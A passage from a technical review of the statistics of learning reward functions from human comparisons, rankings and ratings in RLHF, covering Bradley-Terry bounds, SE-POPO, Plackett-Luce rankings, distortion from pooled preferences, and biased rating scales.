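At gaps of 5 and 10, the good answer loses about four times in this many comparisons. Comparing A directly with B reaches the same precision after about 17 comparisons. An estimate with an error as large as the difference is still only weak evidence, but halving the error takes four times as many comparisons in every row, so the ratios stay the same.

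Ratings with fixed noise do not have this problem. If each rating has a random error of one unit, four ratings of an answer give a standard error of 0.5, however good or bad the other answers are. On a real form the noise may not stay fixed, since a labeler might give both A and B the maximum of 7. Real comparisons are also less informative at large gaps than they are in the model. If raters click the wrong button once in a thousand comparisons, 88,000 comparisons with C contain about 88 misclicks, far more than the two to four genuine losses.

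A learner can get by with far fewer comparisons if it chooses them well. Suppose two answers differ in quality by 10 units, and four other answers fall between them, spaced 2 units apart. The learner can measure the five small gaps and add them up. About 190 comparisons per gap, or 950 in total, give the same precision as 88,000 direct comparisons.

### How the flat curve led to exponential bounds

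To prove that a learner finds a good policy, theorists usually bound its error in predicting win rates and then convert this into a bound on its error in rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of the curve that maps reward gaps to win rates. A proof that covers every possible pair of answers must use the smallest slope, which is about $e^{-R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward gap. The bound on the reward error then contains a factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$.

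The Preference-to-Reward theorem has this weakness, since its bound on comparisons contains the factor one over the slope squared. For single steps of the kitchen robot, that factor is about 26. If raters compared whole runs of 10 steps, whose rewards can differ by 10, it would be about 485 million. The slope is squared partly because the theorem covers many link functions, so the bound doesn't reflect that win rates near 100% also fluctuate less under the Bradley-Terry model. Even without the square, the factor for whole runs would be 22,000.

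*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar bound for XPO, an algorithm that builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the best policy raises an answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, so DPO treats the change in log probability as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. XPO adds an exploration term that makes the original model's answers less likely, which pushes the model to try new ones. In each round, a rater compares an answer from the current model with one from the original model.

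The bound on XPO's error contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$. Since the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$, or about 55 times for each extra unit of reward range. In a footnote, Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and noted that every earlier guarantee had it too. They did not prove that it was unavoidable, but later researchers took the remark as a conjecture that it might be.

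### SE-POPO's moving opponent

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They attribute the exponential number of comparisons to the choice of model that supplies the second answer in each one. As the chatbot improves, it beats the original model almost every time, whether its answers are good or excellent, so comparisons with the original model no longer help it improve.

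Xie and colleagues had rejected the alternative of drawing both answers from the current model, because the learner may then fail to explore when the KL penalty is weak. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, is a compromise. It divides training into intervals and keeps the opponent fixed during each one. The policy trained by the end of one interval becomes the opponent for the next.

Within an interval, SE-POPO runs a subroutine called POPO, which also changes the exploration bonus. POPO favours reward models that fit the data and predict a high probability of beating the current opponent, rather than a high reward as in earlier algorithms. Comparisons measure this probability directly, so the proof doesn't have to divide by the slope at this stage. The proof bounds the preference regret, which is how far the chatbot's win rate against the opponent falls short of the best policy's, added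 up over all rounds. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, this regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and the reward range does not appear in the bound.

The aim, however, is a high reward, not just a high win rate. The central lemma of the paper connects the two. Let $y$ be the chatbot's answer, $y'$ the opponent's and $y^*$ the best possible one. If $y$ is at most one unit better than $y'$, then

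$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 8 and the chatbot's answer has a reward of 5.5. Against an opponent's answer with a reward of 0, the best answer wins 99.97% of the time and the chatbot's answer wins 99.6%, so a gap of 2.5 in reward changes the win rate by less than half a percentage point. Against an opponent's answer with a reward of 5, they win 95% and 62% of the time, a difference of 33 points. The lemma still needs the factor $R_{\max}$ because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. If the best answer's reward were 50 above the opponent's instead of 3, its win rate would be only 5 points higher.

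The lemma applies only when the opponent is good enough, so SE-POPO has to find such an opponent first. If the opponent is poor, the best policy beats it almost always. POPO then learns a policy that wins nearly as often, which must be clearly better than the opponent. Even a win rate of 73% corresponds to a lead of one unit. The new policy becomes the next opponent, and after about $R_{\max}$ intervals the opponent is close to the best policy. SE-POPO therefore improves the opponent in small steps, like the chain of intermediate answers that reduced the number of comparisons from 88,000 to 950.

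The resulting bound on the number of samples is

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log N}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the model of preferences and $N$ the number of candidate reward functions. Raising the reward range from 5 to 6 multiplies this bound by 3.6 instead of 55. The proof in the main text assumes that win probabilities are weighted sums of known features, and Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models in an appendix. The KL penalty must also become weaker as the number of rounds grows.

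### Small gains in the experiments

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A reward model replaced human raters, and training lasted three rounds. They simplified the exploration bonus because the full version requires the chatbot to write new answers during every update, which was too slow. The table shows the results after the third round. The first two columns use prompts similar to those in training and the same reward model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public chatbot benchmarks that usually use a GPT model as judge, and the AlpacaEval score is corrected for answer length.

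| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | −2.33 | 36.10% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.01% | −2.09 | 38.23% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | −2.03 | 40.12% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO is ahead in every column, but its lead over XPO is only 0.3 percentage points on the held-out prompts and 1.9 on AlpacaEval. When Xie and colleagues tested XPO with a similar set-up, they warned that changing the random seed alone could shift win rates on chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. The SE-POPO experiment also didn't vary the reward range, so it doesn't test the theorem's main claim.

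In a separate, more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent. They used iterative DPO, drawing either both answers from the current model or one from the current model and one from the original. After two rounds, both versions beat the original model about 87% of the time. After three, the win rate was 91.2% with both answers from the current model and 89.4% with one from each. According to the paper's text, rewards also improved much more from the second round to the third when both answers came from the current model. The accompanying table shows the reverse, but two of its entries appear to be swapped, since the text agrees with the paper's main results.

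### What the polynomial bound leaves unsettled

A bound that is polynomial in the reward range can still be very large. At a range of 10, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ in Chen and colleagues' bound is 10 million, while the factor $e^B$ in Zhao and colleagues' bound for the KL-regularised problem is 22,000. The two bounds concern different settings and leave out constants, but judged on these factors alone, the polynomial becomes smaller once the range exceeds about 21. When two answers differ in reward by that much, the worse one wins less than once in a billion comparisons. Chen and colleagues do not show that the seventh power is necessary.

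Later work has removed the range from the part of the bound that matters most in the long run. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, call the exponential factor an artefact of loose analysis. Their proof separates early rounds, when the learner is still very uncertain, from later ones. In the later rounds, the final policy's answer is within one unit of the best answer, where the logistic curve is still steep. They argue that the same proof technique would improve the bounds for most existing algorithms without changing the algorithms.

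Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reach a similar result with an algorithm called GINOP, which chooses both options of a pair together. It looks for the pair with the highest sum of three numbers: the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the gap between them. As it learns, both options approach the best one, so the gap approaches zero, where the slope has its maximum of 0.25. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most about

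$$2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$$

where $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope. The first term matches the best possible rate, and from this Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

If the reward range is large, that conclusion holds only after a very long time. With ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is 22 million, and the first term overtakes it only after about 1.2 trillion rounds. The bound of Lee and colleagues also keeps an exponential factor, in a term that matters less with more data. These papers therefore improve on SE-POPO's bound when data are plentiful, but not necessarily when they are scarce. In simulations with 30 options and only 2,000 rounds, however, GINOP had lower regret than every competitor except one, which performed about equally well and also avoids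 the dependence on $\kappa$.

### Ranking more than two options

Asking the rater to rank several answers also gets more information from each query. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, in which the rater picks the best answer with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the rater puts the best one first with probability 0.67 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct 49% of the time.

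An ordinary ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent, so the saving may be smaller than that number suggests. If a labeler misreads one of nine answers, they may put it in the wrong place relative to all eight others, making eight of the 36 comparisons wrong for the same reason. Wang, Liu and Jin proved a saving of up to a factor of $K$ for their own interface but doubted that real raters would achieve it.

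The saving also depends on what the rater reports. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that if the rater only names the best of $K$ options, finding a near-best option takes as many queries as it does with pairs, up to a constant factor. Having the rater rank the top few options reduces the number. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that naming only the winner doesn't give a faster rate for ranking all the options either. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports that, in experiments with a driving task and a lunar-landing game, learning the reward from full rankings of three options worked as well as learning it from picks of the best of five.

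In three earlier papers that Lee and colleagues reviewed, however, the error bound grows with the square or cube of $K$, the number of answers in each ranking, as if longer rankings made learning harder. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, has an error bound whose main term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$ after $T$ rankings. By this bound, going from pairs to rankings of nine answers cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of 4.5, even though each ranking contains 36 pairs. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case, so a larger reduction may be possible.

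M-AUPO chooses which answers to put in the list. One version scores each pair by the uncertainty about its reward gap, multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve at the estimated gap. It adds answers one at a time and stops when another would lower the list's average score. An answer that is clearly worse than the rest usually stays out, because the outcomes of its comparisons are nearly certain. The algorithm then splits the ranking into pairs and trains on them as if they were independent, as chatbot developers commonly do. Lee and colleagues prove that the bound has the same main term as when the algorithm fits the full Plackett-Luce model, and this version did better in their simulations.

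In those simulations, the error fell as the lists grew longer. Lee and colleagues also used real questions and answers from two public datasets, but a reward model supplied the true rewards, so the experiments do not show whether human rankings are independent enough to give the same benefit. Theorists have also begun to relax the Plackett-Luce assumption. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares full rankings with winner-only feedback under a broader class of noise, but does not resolve the cases in between, such as when a rater ranks only the top three of nine answers.

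## What comparisons cannot reveal, even with unlimited data

Suppose a chatbot has to use the same writing style for two prompts that users send equally often. On the first prompt, style A has a true reward 1 higher than style B. On the second, style B's reward is higher by some positive amount $u$. Raters who never make mistakes will always choose A on the first prompt and B on the second, whether $u$ is 0.01 or 100. But A is better overall if $u$ is below 1, and B is better if $u$ is above 1. Collecting more comparisons would not show which style is better overall, because every rater would give the same two answers.

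The problem disappears if the chatbot can use A for the first prompt and B for the second. Real models can't always do this, because an update that improves one answer may make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO training run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start.

Whitfill and Slocum turn the two-prompt example into a theorem. Two developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Error-free comparisons give both developers the same dataset, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons trains the same model for both. If the choice is between one model that is better on the first prompt and another that is better on the second, one developer gets the wrong model.

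### Infallible raters and unknown link functions

Even a single prompt can cause this problem if the chatbot's results are uncertain. Wang, Liu and Jin give an example with three outcomes, which we can think of as an excellent, a decent and a poor answer. The chatbot can either always give the decent answer or gamble, giving the excellent answer half the time and the poor one half the time. If the three rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble averages −0.25, so the decent answer is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble averages 0.25 and is better. Raters always choose the better of two answers, so their choices are the same in both cases.

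Errors help only if the learner knows how they depend on the reward gap. In Wang, Liu and Jin's other example, the excellent answer beats the decent one 70% of the time, the decent one beats the poor one 80% of the time, and the excellent one beats the poor one 90.3% of the time. At least two link functions fit these numbers. One is the logistic curve. The other is a straight line that becomes about half as steep once the gap exceeds 0.3. Now let the gamble give the excellent answer 61% of the time and the poor one 39%:

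| Link function | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Average reward of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Bent line | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

The safe option is better under the logistic curve and the gamble is better under the bent line. (The paper's appendix has the 61% and 39% the wrong way round, which would make the safe option better under both.)

The wrong choice here loses only about 1% of the gap between the excellent and the poor answer. Link functions differ more when win rates are close to 100%. Suppose style A wins 70% of comparisons on each of seven prompts, and style B wins 99.9% on an eighth. Under the logistic curve, B's advantage on the eighth prompt is 8.2 times A's advantage on each of the others, so B is better overall. Under the normal curve, another common choice, the ratio is only 5.9, so A is better.

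Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a learner can sometimes work out the link function from the comparisons themselves. If one answer beats a second 60% of the time and the second beats a third 60% of the time, the two reward gaps must be equal, whatever the link function, so the gap between the first and the third is twice as large. If the first beats the third 69% of the time, then a 69% win rate corresponds to twice the gap of a 60% win rate. With enough answers of different quality, the learner can measure the whole link function this way, except for the unit of reward. The unit doesn't matter if the developer sets a fixed limit on how far the model may move from its starting point.

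Wang, Liu and Jin's example has only three answers, and the reward gaps between them are unequal, so the learner has no equal gaps to match. Kallus's method also requires that raters make errors and that the same curve relate reward gaps to raters' choices for every prompt.

### Post-training as an election

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that the two-prompt problem affects every language model. They use a simplified picture of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model trained on general text into a chatbot or a reasoning model. In this picture, the model already has a fixed set of skills, and post-training only changes which skill it uses for which prompt. They cite, among other evidence, the finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, which would be surprising if the model were learning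 a new skill. They acknowledge that researchers still debate the mechanism.

Some groups of prompts look the same to the model, so it has to treat all the prompts in a group the same way. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi compare this to an election in which prompts are voters, skills are candidates, and each group is a district that elects one candidate. The following table adds numbers to one of their examples. It has three mathematics problems that the model can't tell apart.

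| Skill | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Trial and error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Checking every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 of 6 |

Checking every step earns the most reward in total but is not the best skill for any single problem. A developer who fits one Bradley-Terry reward per skill to these comparisons will choose direct solving, because it wins most often. A better algorithm would not help, because every comparison would have the same result if checking earned 0.1 on each problem instead of 0.9, and direct solving would then be the best choice.

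Counting wins in this way is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the proof that standard reward models effectively implement it, and illustrates the result with a vote on colours. Two people out of five rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so a trained model would favour red even though most people like blue best. Red could still be the right choice if the two people who rank it first strongly dislike blue, but the rankings do not show whether they do. Another weakness of the Borda count, mentioned in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), is that adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner.

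Social choice theorists measure such losses by distortion, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the option chosen. In the table, the distortion of choosing direct solving is 2.7/2, or 1.35. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons, there is some true reward for which the distortion is at least proportional to the square root of the number of skills. This holds even with unlimited data and raters who judge new answers throughout training.

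A simplified version of the proof uses 100 skills and a model that can't tell any prompts apart. The prompts are divided into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite skill. Whatever policy the algorithm learns, it uses at least one of these ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that this skill gives a reward of 1 on the prompts in its group, where every other skill gives almost nothing, and that every skill gives about 0.01 on all other prompts. The comparisons do not rule out these rewards. Always using the neglected skill would give an average reward of 0.109, but the learned policy gets at most 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 skills and 100 groups, this lower bound is about 51.

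This is a worst case because, in the proof, the true reward is chosen after the algorithm has settled on a policy. Nobody knows how many separate skills a real model has, or whether the rewards that matter in practice are this lopsided. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how much a typical chatbot loses.

### A simulated annotator that disfavours backtracking

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi expect reasoning to suffer most, since careful methods often look wasteful on any single problem. Their example is backtracking, in which a model goes back to check or redo a step. On ten reasoning problems, most of DeepSeek R1's backtracking corrected no error. Backtracking may still be a good general strategy if the model can't predict when it will be needed.

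They then tested whether an annotator would reward backtracking. They took 50 questions each from the MATH and LiveBench datasets and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each question. They chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator, using either detailed instructions modelled on OpenAI's or a short request to pick the better solution. The table shows how often it preferred the answer with backtracking.

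| Answers in each pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Detailed | 41% | 22% |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 30% | 6% |
| Shortest with backtracking, shortest without | Detailed | 44% | 28% |
| Shortest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 30% | 22% |

The preference against backtracking is weaker when both answers are the shortest of their kind, so length explains only part of it. A bigger limitation is that both answers in every pair are correct, so the test leaves out the cases where backtracking is most useful. In those cases the direct answer is wrong, and an annotator would presumably choose the one with backtracking. Annotators who gave scores might also score the direct answer higher when both are correct, but their scores could show that the difference is small. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi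 did not collect scores or train a model on these comparisons, so the test supports only part of their argument.

### What rater errors reveal about strength

These results do not contradict Wang, Liu and Jin's proof that comparisons are enough to learn a near-optimal policy, because that proof assumes that raters make errors and that the learner knows the link function. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, raters in the two-prompt example choose A on the first prompt 73% of the time. On the second prompt, they choose B 62% of the time if $u$ is 0.5 and 88% of the time if $u$ is 2. The learner can therefore use the error rates to tell which advantage is larger.

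This depends on the exact form of the errors. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also consider a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, in which an answer wins in proportion to its reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{r(A)}{r(A) + r(B)}$$

If an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its reward, the better of two answers wins 75% of the time whether their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03. Comparisons then reveal the ratio of the rewards on each prompt but not their scale. If A wins 75% of the time on one prompt and B wins 75% of the time on another, the learner can't tell which prompt has the larger difference in reward. Under the usual model, the win rate depends on that difference, so differences of 0.6 and 0.06 would give win rates of 65% and 51%.

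With linear scores, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of skills rather than its square root. The bound is higher because this theorem allows some prompts to have much more at stake than others, not because of errors. The earlier bound holds even if the rewards for each prompt add up to 1.

More comparisons can't distinguish the two models, because the linear version is the logistic one with the logarithm of the reward in place of the reward. A developer who uses the logistic curve in effect assumes which of the two quantities the chatbot should maximise.

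### Pooled comparisons from different users

Even if every rater follows the logistic model exactly, pooling their comparisons can hide the strength of their preferences. Suppose 10% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 10 units of reward, and the other 90% prefer B by 0.5. On average, A is better by 0.55. But B wins 56% of comparisons, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so the strength of the minority's preference adds little to A's win rate. If all users preferred B by 0.24, B would also win 56%. When each user gives only one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, even though A is better on average in the first and B is better in the second.

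Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average reward this can cost. Let $\beta$ be the largest possible gap between two answers for any user, in the logistic units used so far. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$. The guarantee gets worse as users choose more consistently, again because their errors are what reveal how strong their preferences are. Methods that compute the von Neumann winner achieve this bound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a single reward model and then maximise its reward, has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\beta$. If developers limit how far the model being optimised may move from its starting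 point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model would write before RLHF. Without this mismatch, and with a cap on the learned rewards, the distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

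Developers can also reduce the loss by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that adapts a chatbot's answers to the groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. Each group gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population. The distortion for a group approaches 1 if its members share a favourite answer that the chatbot can always give them. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether real choices reveal strength of preference as the model assumes.

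### Whether people's errors track strength

Comparisons can reveal strength of preference only if people choose less consistently when they care less. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence that they do. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged some of the pairs again in a later session. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This difference rests on 75 repeated comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

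Even a clear relationship between how consistently people prefer an answer and how much better it is would not be enough, because the relationship must also be the same for all kinds of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will reject an answer with an obvious spelling error almost as reliably as one with dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats correcting the spelling and removing the dangerous advice as about equally large improvements. In such cases, people's consistency reflects how easily they can see the difference rather than how much it matters.

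Reward models may also fail to learn from disagreement in the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they disagreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. If the models had learned preference strength from the disagreement, they should have predicted smaller gaps for the disputed pairs.

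Response time might be a better source. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it clearly favours one, so strong preferences lead to fast decisions. In the example with 10% and 90% of users, the model predicts that the minority decides in about a fifth of the time the majority takes, which would distinguish the two populations. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice.

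A method that used response times as well as choices outperformed methods that used choices alone, both on synthetic data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. Response times are harder to model when people compare two long chatbot answers, because much of that time is spent reading. Standard datasets for training chatbots also do not record response times.

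### Adding a few ratings

Developers can also ask raters directly for the missing information. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest combining comparisons with a few ratings, based on a theorem from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019). That theorem is about elections in which every voter ranks all the candidates and then says how much they value a few of them.

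Suppose a rater has ranked 100 answers to a prompt. The rater first scores the top answer. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the last answer in the ranking that is worth at least half as much. The rater scores an answer in the middle of the list, and the algorithm continues in the upper or lower half depending on the score. This takes about seven scores. The algorithm repeats the search for a quarter of the top value, an eighth and so on. Seven searches, or about 49 scores, determine the value of every important answer to within a factor of two. The remaining answers are each worth less than a hundredth of the top answer.

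The distortion stays below a constant, however many options there are, if the number of scores per voter grows with the squared logarithm of the number of options. A million options would take about 400 scores per voter. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that growth with the logarithm, unsquared, would be enough. With only one score per voter, the distortion is still proportional to the number of options.

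Zhao, Dai and Awasthi describe the squared logarithm as the number of ratings needed, but in the original theorem it is the number needed from each voter. Their analogy treats prompts as voters, so each prompt needs its own ratings. The saving is therefore large only when each prompt has many options. With 100 options, the rater still has to score about half of them after ranking them all.

The ratings don't have to be exact. Amanatidis and colleagues note that their bounds still hold, with worse constants, if each answer is off by at most a constant factor. If a developer adds up values that may each be anywhere from half to twice the true value and picks the option with the highest total, the distortion is at most four.

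Ordinary rating scales may not meet even this loose requirement. Raters can't use a 1-to-7 scale to show that one improvement matters a hundred times as much as another. If a rater gives a 7 to the best answer for each prompt, the ratings also lose the differences between prompts that they were supposed to supply. Systematic errors, such as favoring long answers, are harmless here only if they stay within the constant factor.

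Whitfill and Slocum tried to avoid these problems by using money as the scale. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labelers estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. After adjusting for the spread of each labeler's values, one pair had a value of 6.34, because the worse answer to a question about data structures was only the error message "#NAME?". Another pair had a value of 0.13, because both answers were accurate and the better one was just more formal and informative. The first value is almost 50 times the second, a difference that a 1-to-7 scale could not show.

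Whitfill and Slocum's checks of the data are less convincing. They argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic, but that model describes the errors raters make on a given pair, not how the gaps vary between pairs. They also report that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. That is partly because only the first model was trained to predict amounts. None of their checks measures whether a labeler would give the same amount twice, and the amounts involved no real money.

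The better evidence is that using the amounts improved decisions. In one experiment, labelers chose between two simple models that differed on only three prompts. A training method that used the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In full chatbot training, the two methods agreed with held-out preferences about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). The method that used the amounts did better where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the difference substantive (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where it judged the difference stylistic (55.6% against 66.7%). The two-prompt example predicts this trade-off, although the gain on substantive differences is small.

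## Proofs that allow for biased raters

The proofs so far assume either that ratings are correct on average or that comparisons follow the true rewards through a known curve. Ji and colleagues study how well a system can learn when raters distort the scale. They find that undistorted comparisons can work better than distorted ratings, but not when the comparisons contain the same distortion.

### A scale that bends but keeps the order

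In the standard model of ratings, the bias can differ from one answer to the next, so a poor answer may get a higher average rating than a good one. Ji and colleagues rule this out by using a different model:

$$\text{rating} = h(r, \varepsilon)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise, and $h$ is a function that the learner doesn't know. The average rating of an answer with reward $r$ is $\bar h(r)$, which must increase with $r$. So a better answer always gets a higher rating on average, but the difference between two ratings may not match the difference in reward.

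The main example is a rater with extreme standards, whose average rating is the square of the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer worth 0.9 gets 0.81 on average, and an answer worth 0.3 gets 0.09. The noise is $r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, so ratings of good answers fluctuate more, and very large errors are more common than under a normal curve.

The model doesn't cover a bias toward long answers. Under that bias, two equally good answers of different lengths get different average ratings, so the average rating is not a function of the reward. Real ratings may not fit the model either. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated short clips of simulated robots, and some used a rating category for only one clip. A bent scale could explain that, but not why raters also often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed rewards. Noise could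 explain those differences, as could preferences that the programmed reward doesn't capture.

### Two cautious learners

Ji and colleagues study a learner that must rely on a fixed dataset of judgements. The main danger is that an answer looks excellent because of one lucky judgement, so both of their algorithms score answers with little data pessimistically.

For ratings they use lower confidence bounds, or LCB. The algorithm averages the ratings of each answer, subtracts a penalty, and picks the answer with the highest remaining score. The penalty is proportional to

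$$\sqrt{\frac{V \log(SA/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $V$ is an upper bound on the variance of a rating, $SA$ is the number of prompt-answer combinations, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $m$ is the number of ratings the answer has. Suppose the penalty comes to $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. An answer that averages 0.7 over 100 ratings keeps a score of 0.65, while an answer with a single rating of 0.9 drops to 0.4.

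For comparisons they use pessimistic maximum likelihood, which Zhu, Jiao and Jordan introduced in 2023. It first fits rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. It then considers all the reward functions close to this fit and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. If raters have compared an answer only twice, its reward varies widely across these functions, so its worst case is poor and the policy tends to avoid it.

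### Lucky ratings and partial coverage

A dataset has partial coverage if it includes enough ratings of the best answers but few or none of some others. LCB can learn the best policy from such data when the noise is roughly normal. Ji and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that LCB can fail when the noise has heavier tails and the learner knows only its variance. For any large enough dataset, there is a problem on which LCB's expected loss is a constant share of the reward range.

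Suppose a dataset has 10,000 ratings of answers to one prompt. Half are ratings of the best answer, and the other 5,000 are spread over a pool of 100 million poor answers, so nearly every one belongs to a different answer. With $\delta = 0.1$, a penalty designed for normal noise subtracts about 6.4 standard deviations from the score of an answer with one rating. Suppose also that each poor answer is one standard deviation worse than the best. The chance that any poor answer gets the top score is less than one in a billion if the noise is normal, but about 60% if the noise has the same variance and the form $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$.

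If the shape of the noise is known, the learner can use a larger penalty, and Theorem 3 shows that LCB then works under partial coverage. Ji and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume the shape is known for human raters. But this knowledge may not be necessary on an ordinary rating form. Ratings on a 1-to-7 scale can't fall outside that range, and the limits of the scale are enough to set a safe penalty.

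The failure also depends on the number of answers growing with the data. In the proof, the number of answers is the square of the number of ratings, so most poor answers never get a second rating. With any fixed set of answers, the ratings would accumulate and LCB would eventually find the best answer.

### The squared scale

Even when the dataset covers every answer well, a bent scale can slow learning. With $n$ ratings, the learner knows the average ratings to within about $\sqrt{V/n}$. To find the resulting error in reward, it has to undo the distortion, so Theorem 2 gives a loss of about

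$$\bar h^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt{V/n}\right)$$

Taking the square root to undo the square turns $n^{-1/2}$ into $n^{-1/4}$. At $n = 10{,}000$, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. At the slower rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

The slow rate appears only where the scale is flat, as the squared scale is near zero. Suppose each of two answers has 5,000 ratings, and each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5 regardless of the reward. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.01.

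| True rewards | Average ratings | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.36 | 11 |

The learner can barely detect a gap of 0.1 near zero, which is as hard to detect as a gap of 0.01 in the middle of the scale. The squared scale therefore requires a lot of data only on prompts where even the best answer is almost worthless.

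Ji and colleagues prove that the loss under the squared scale shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Their proof that it can be this slow fails because it places the two answers at and just above a reward of 0.5, where the scale is not flat. Moving the answers to zero would not fix the proof, since the noise in their example vanishes there. The slow rate requires noise that persists near zero, as in the table.

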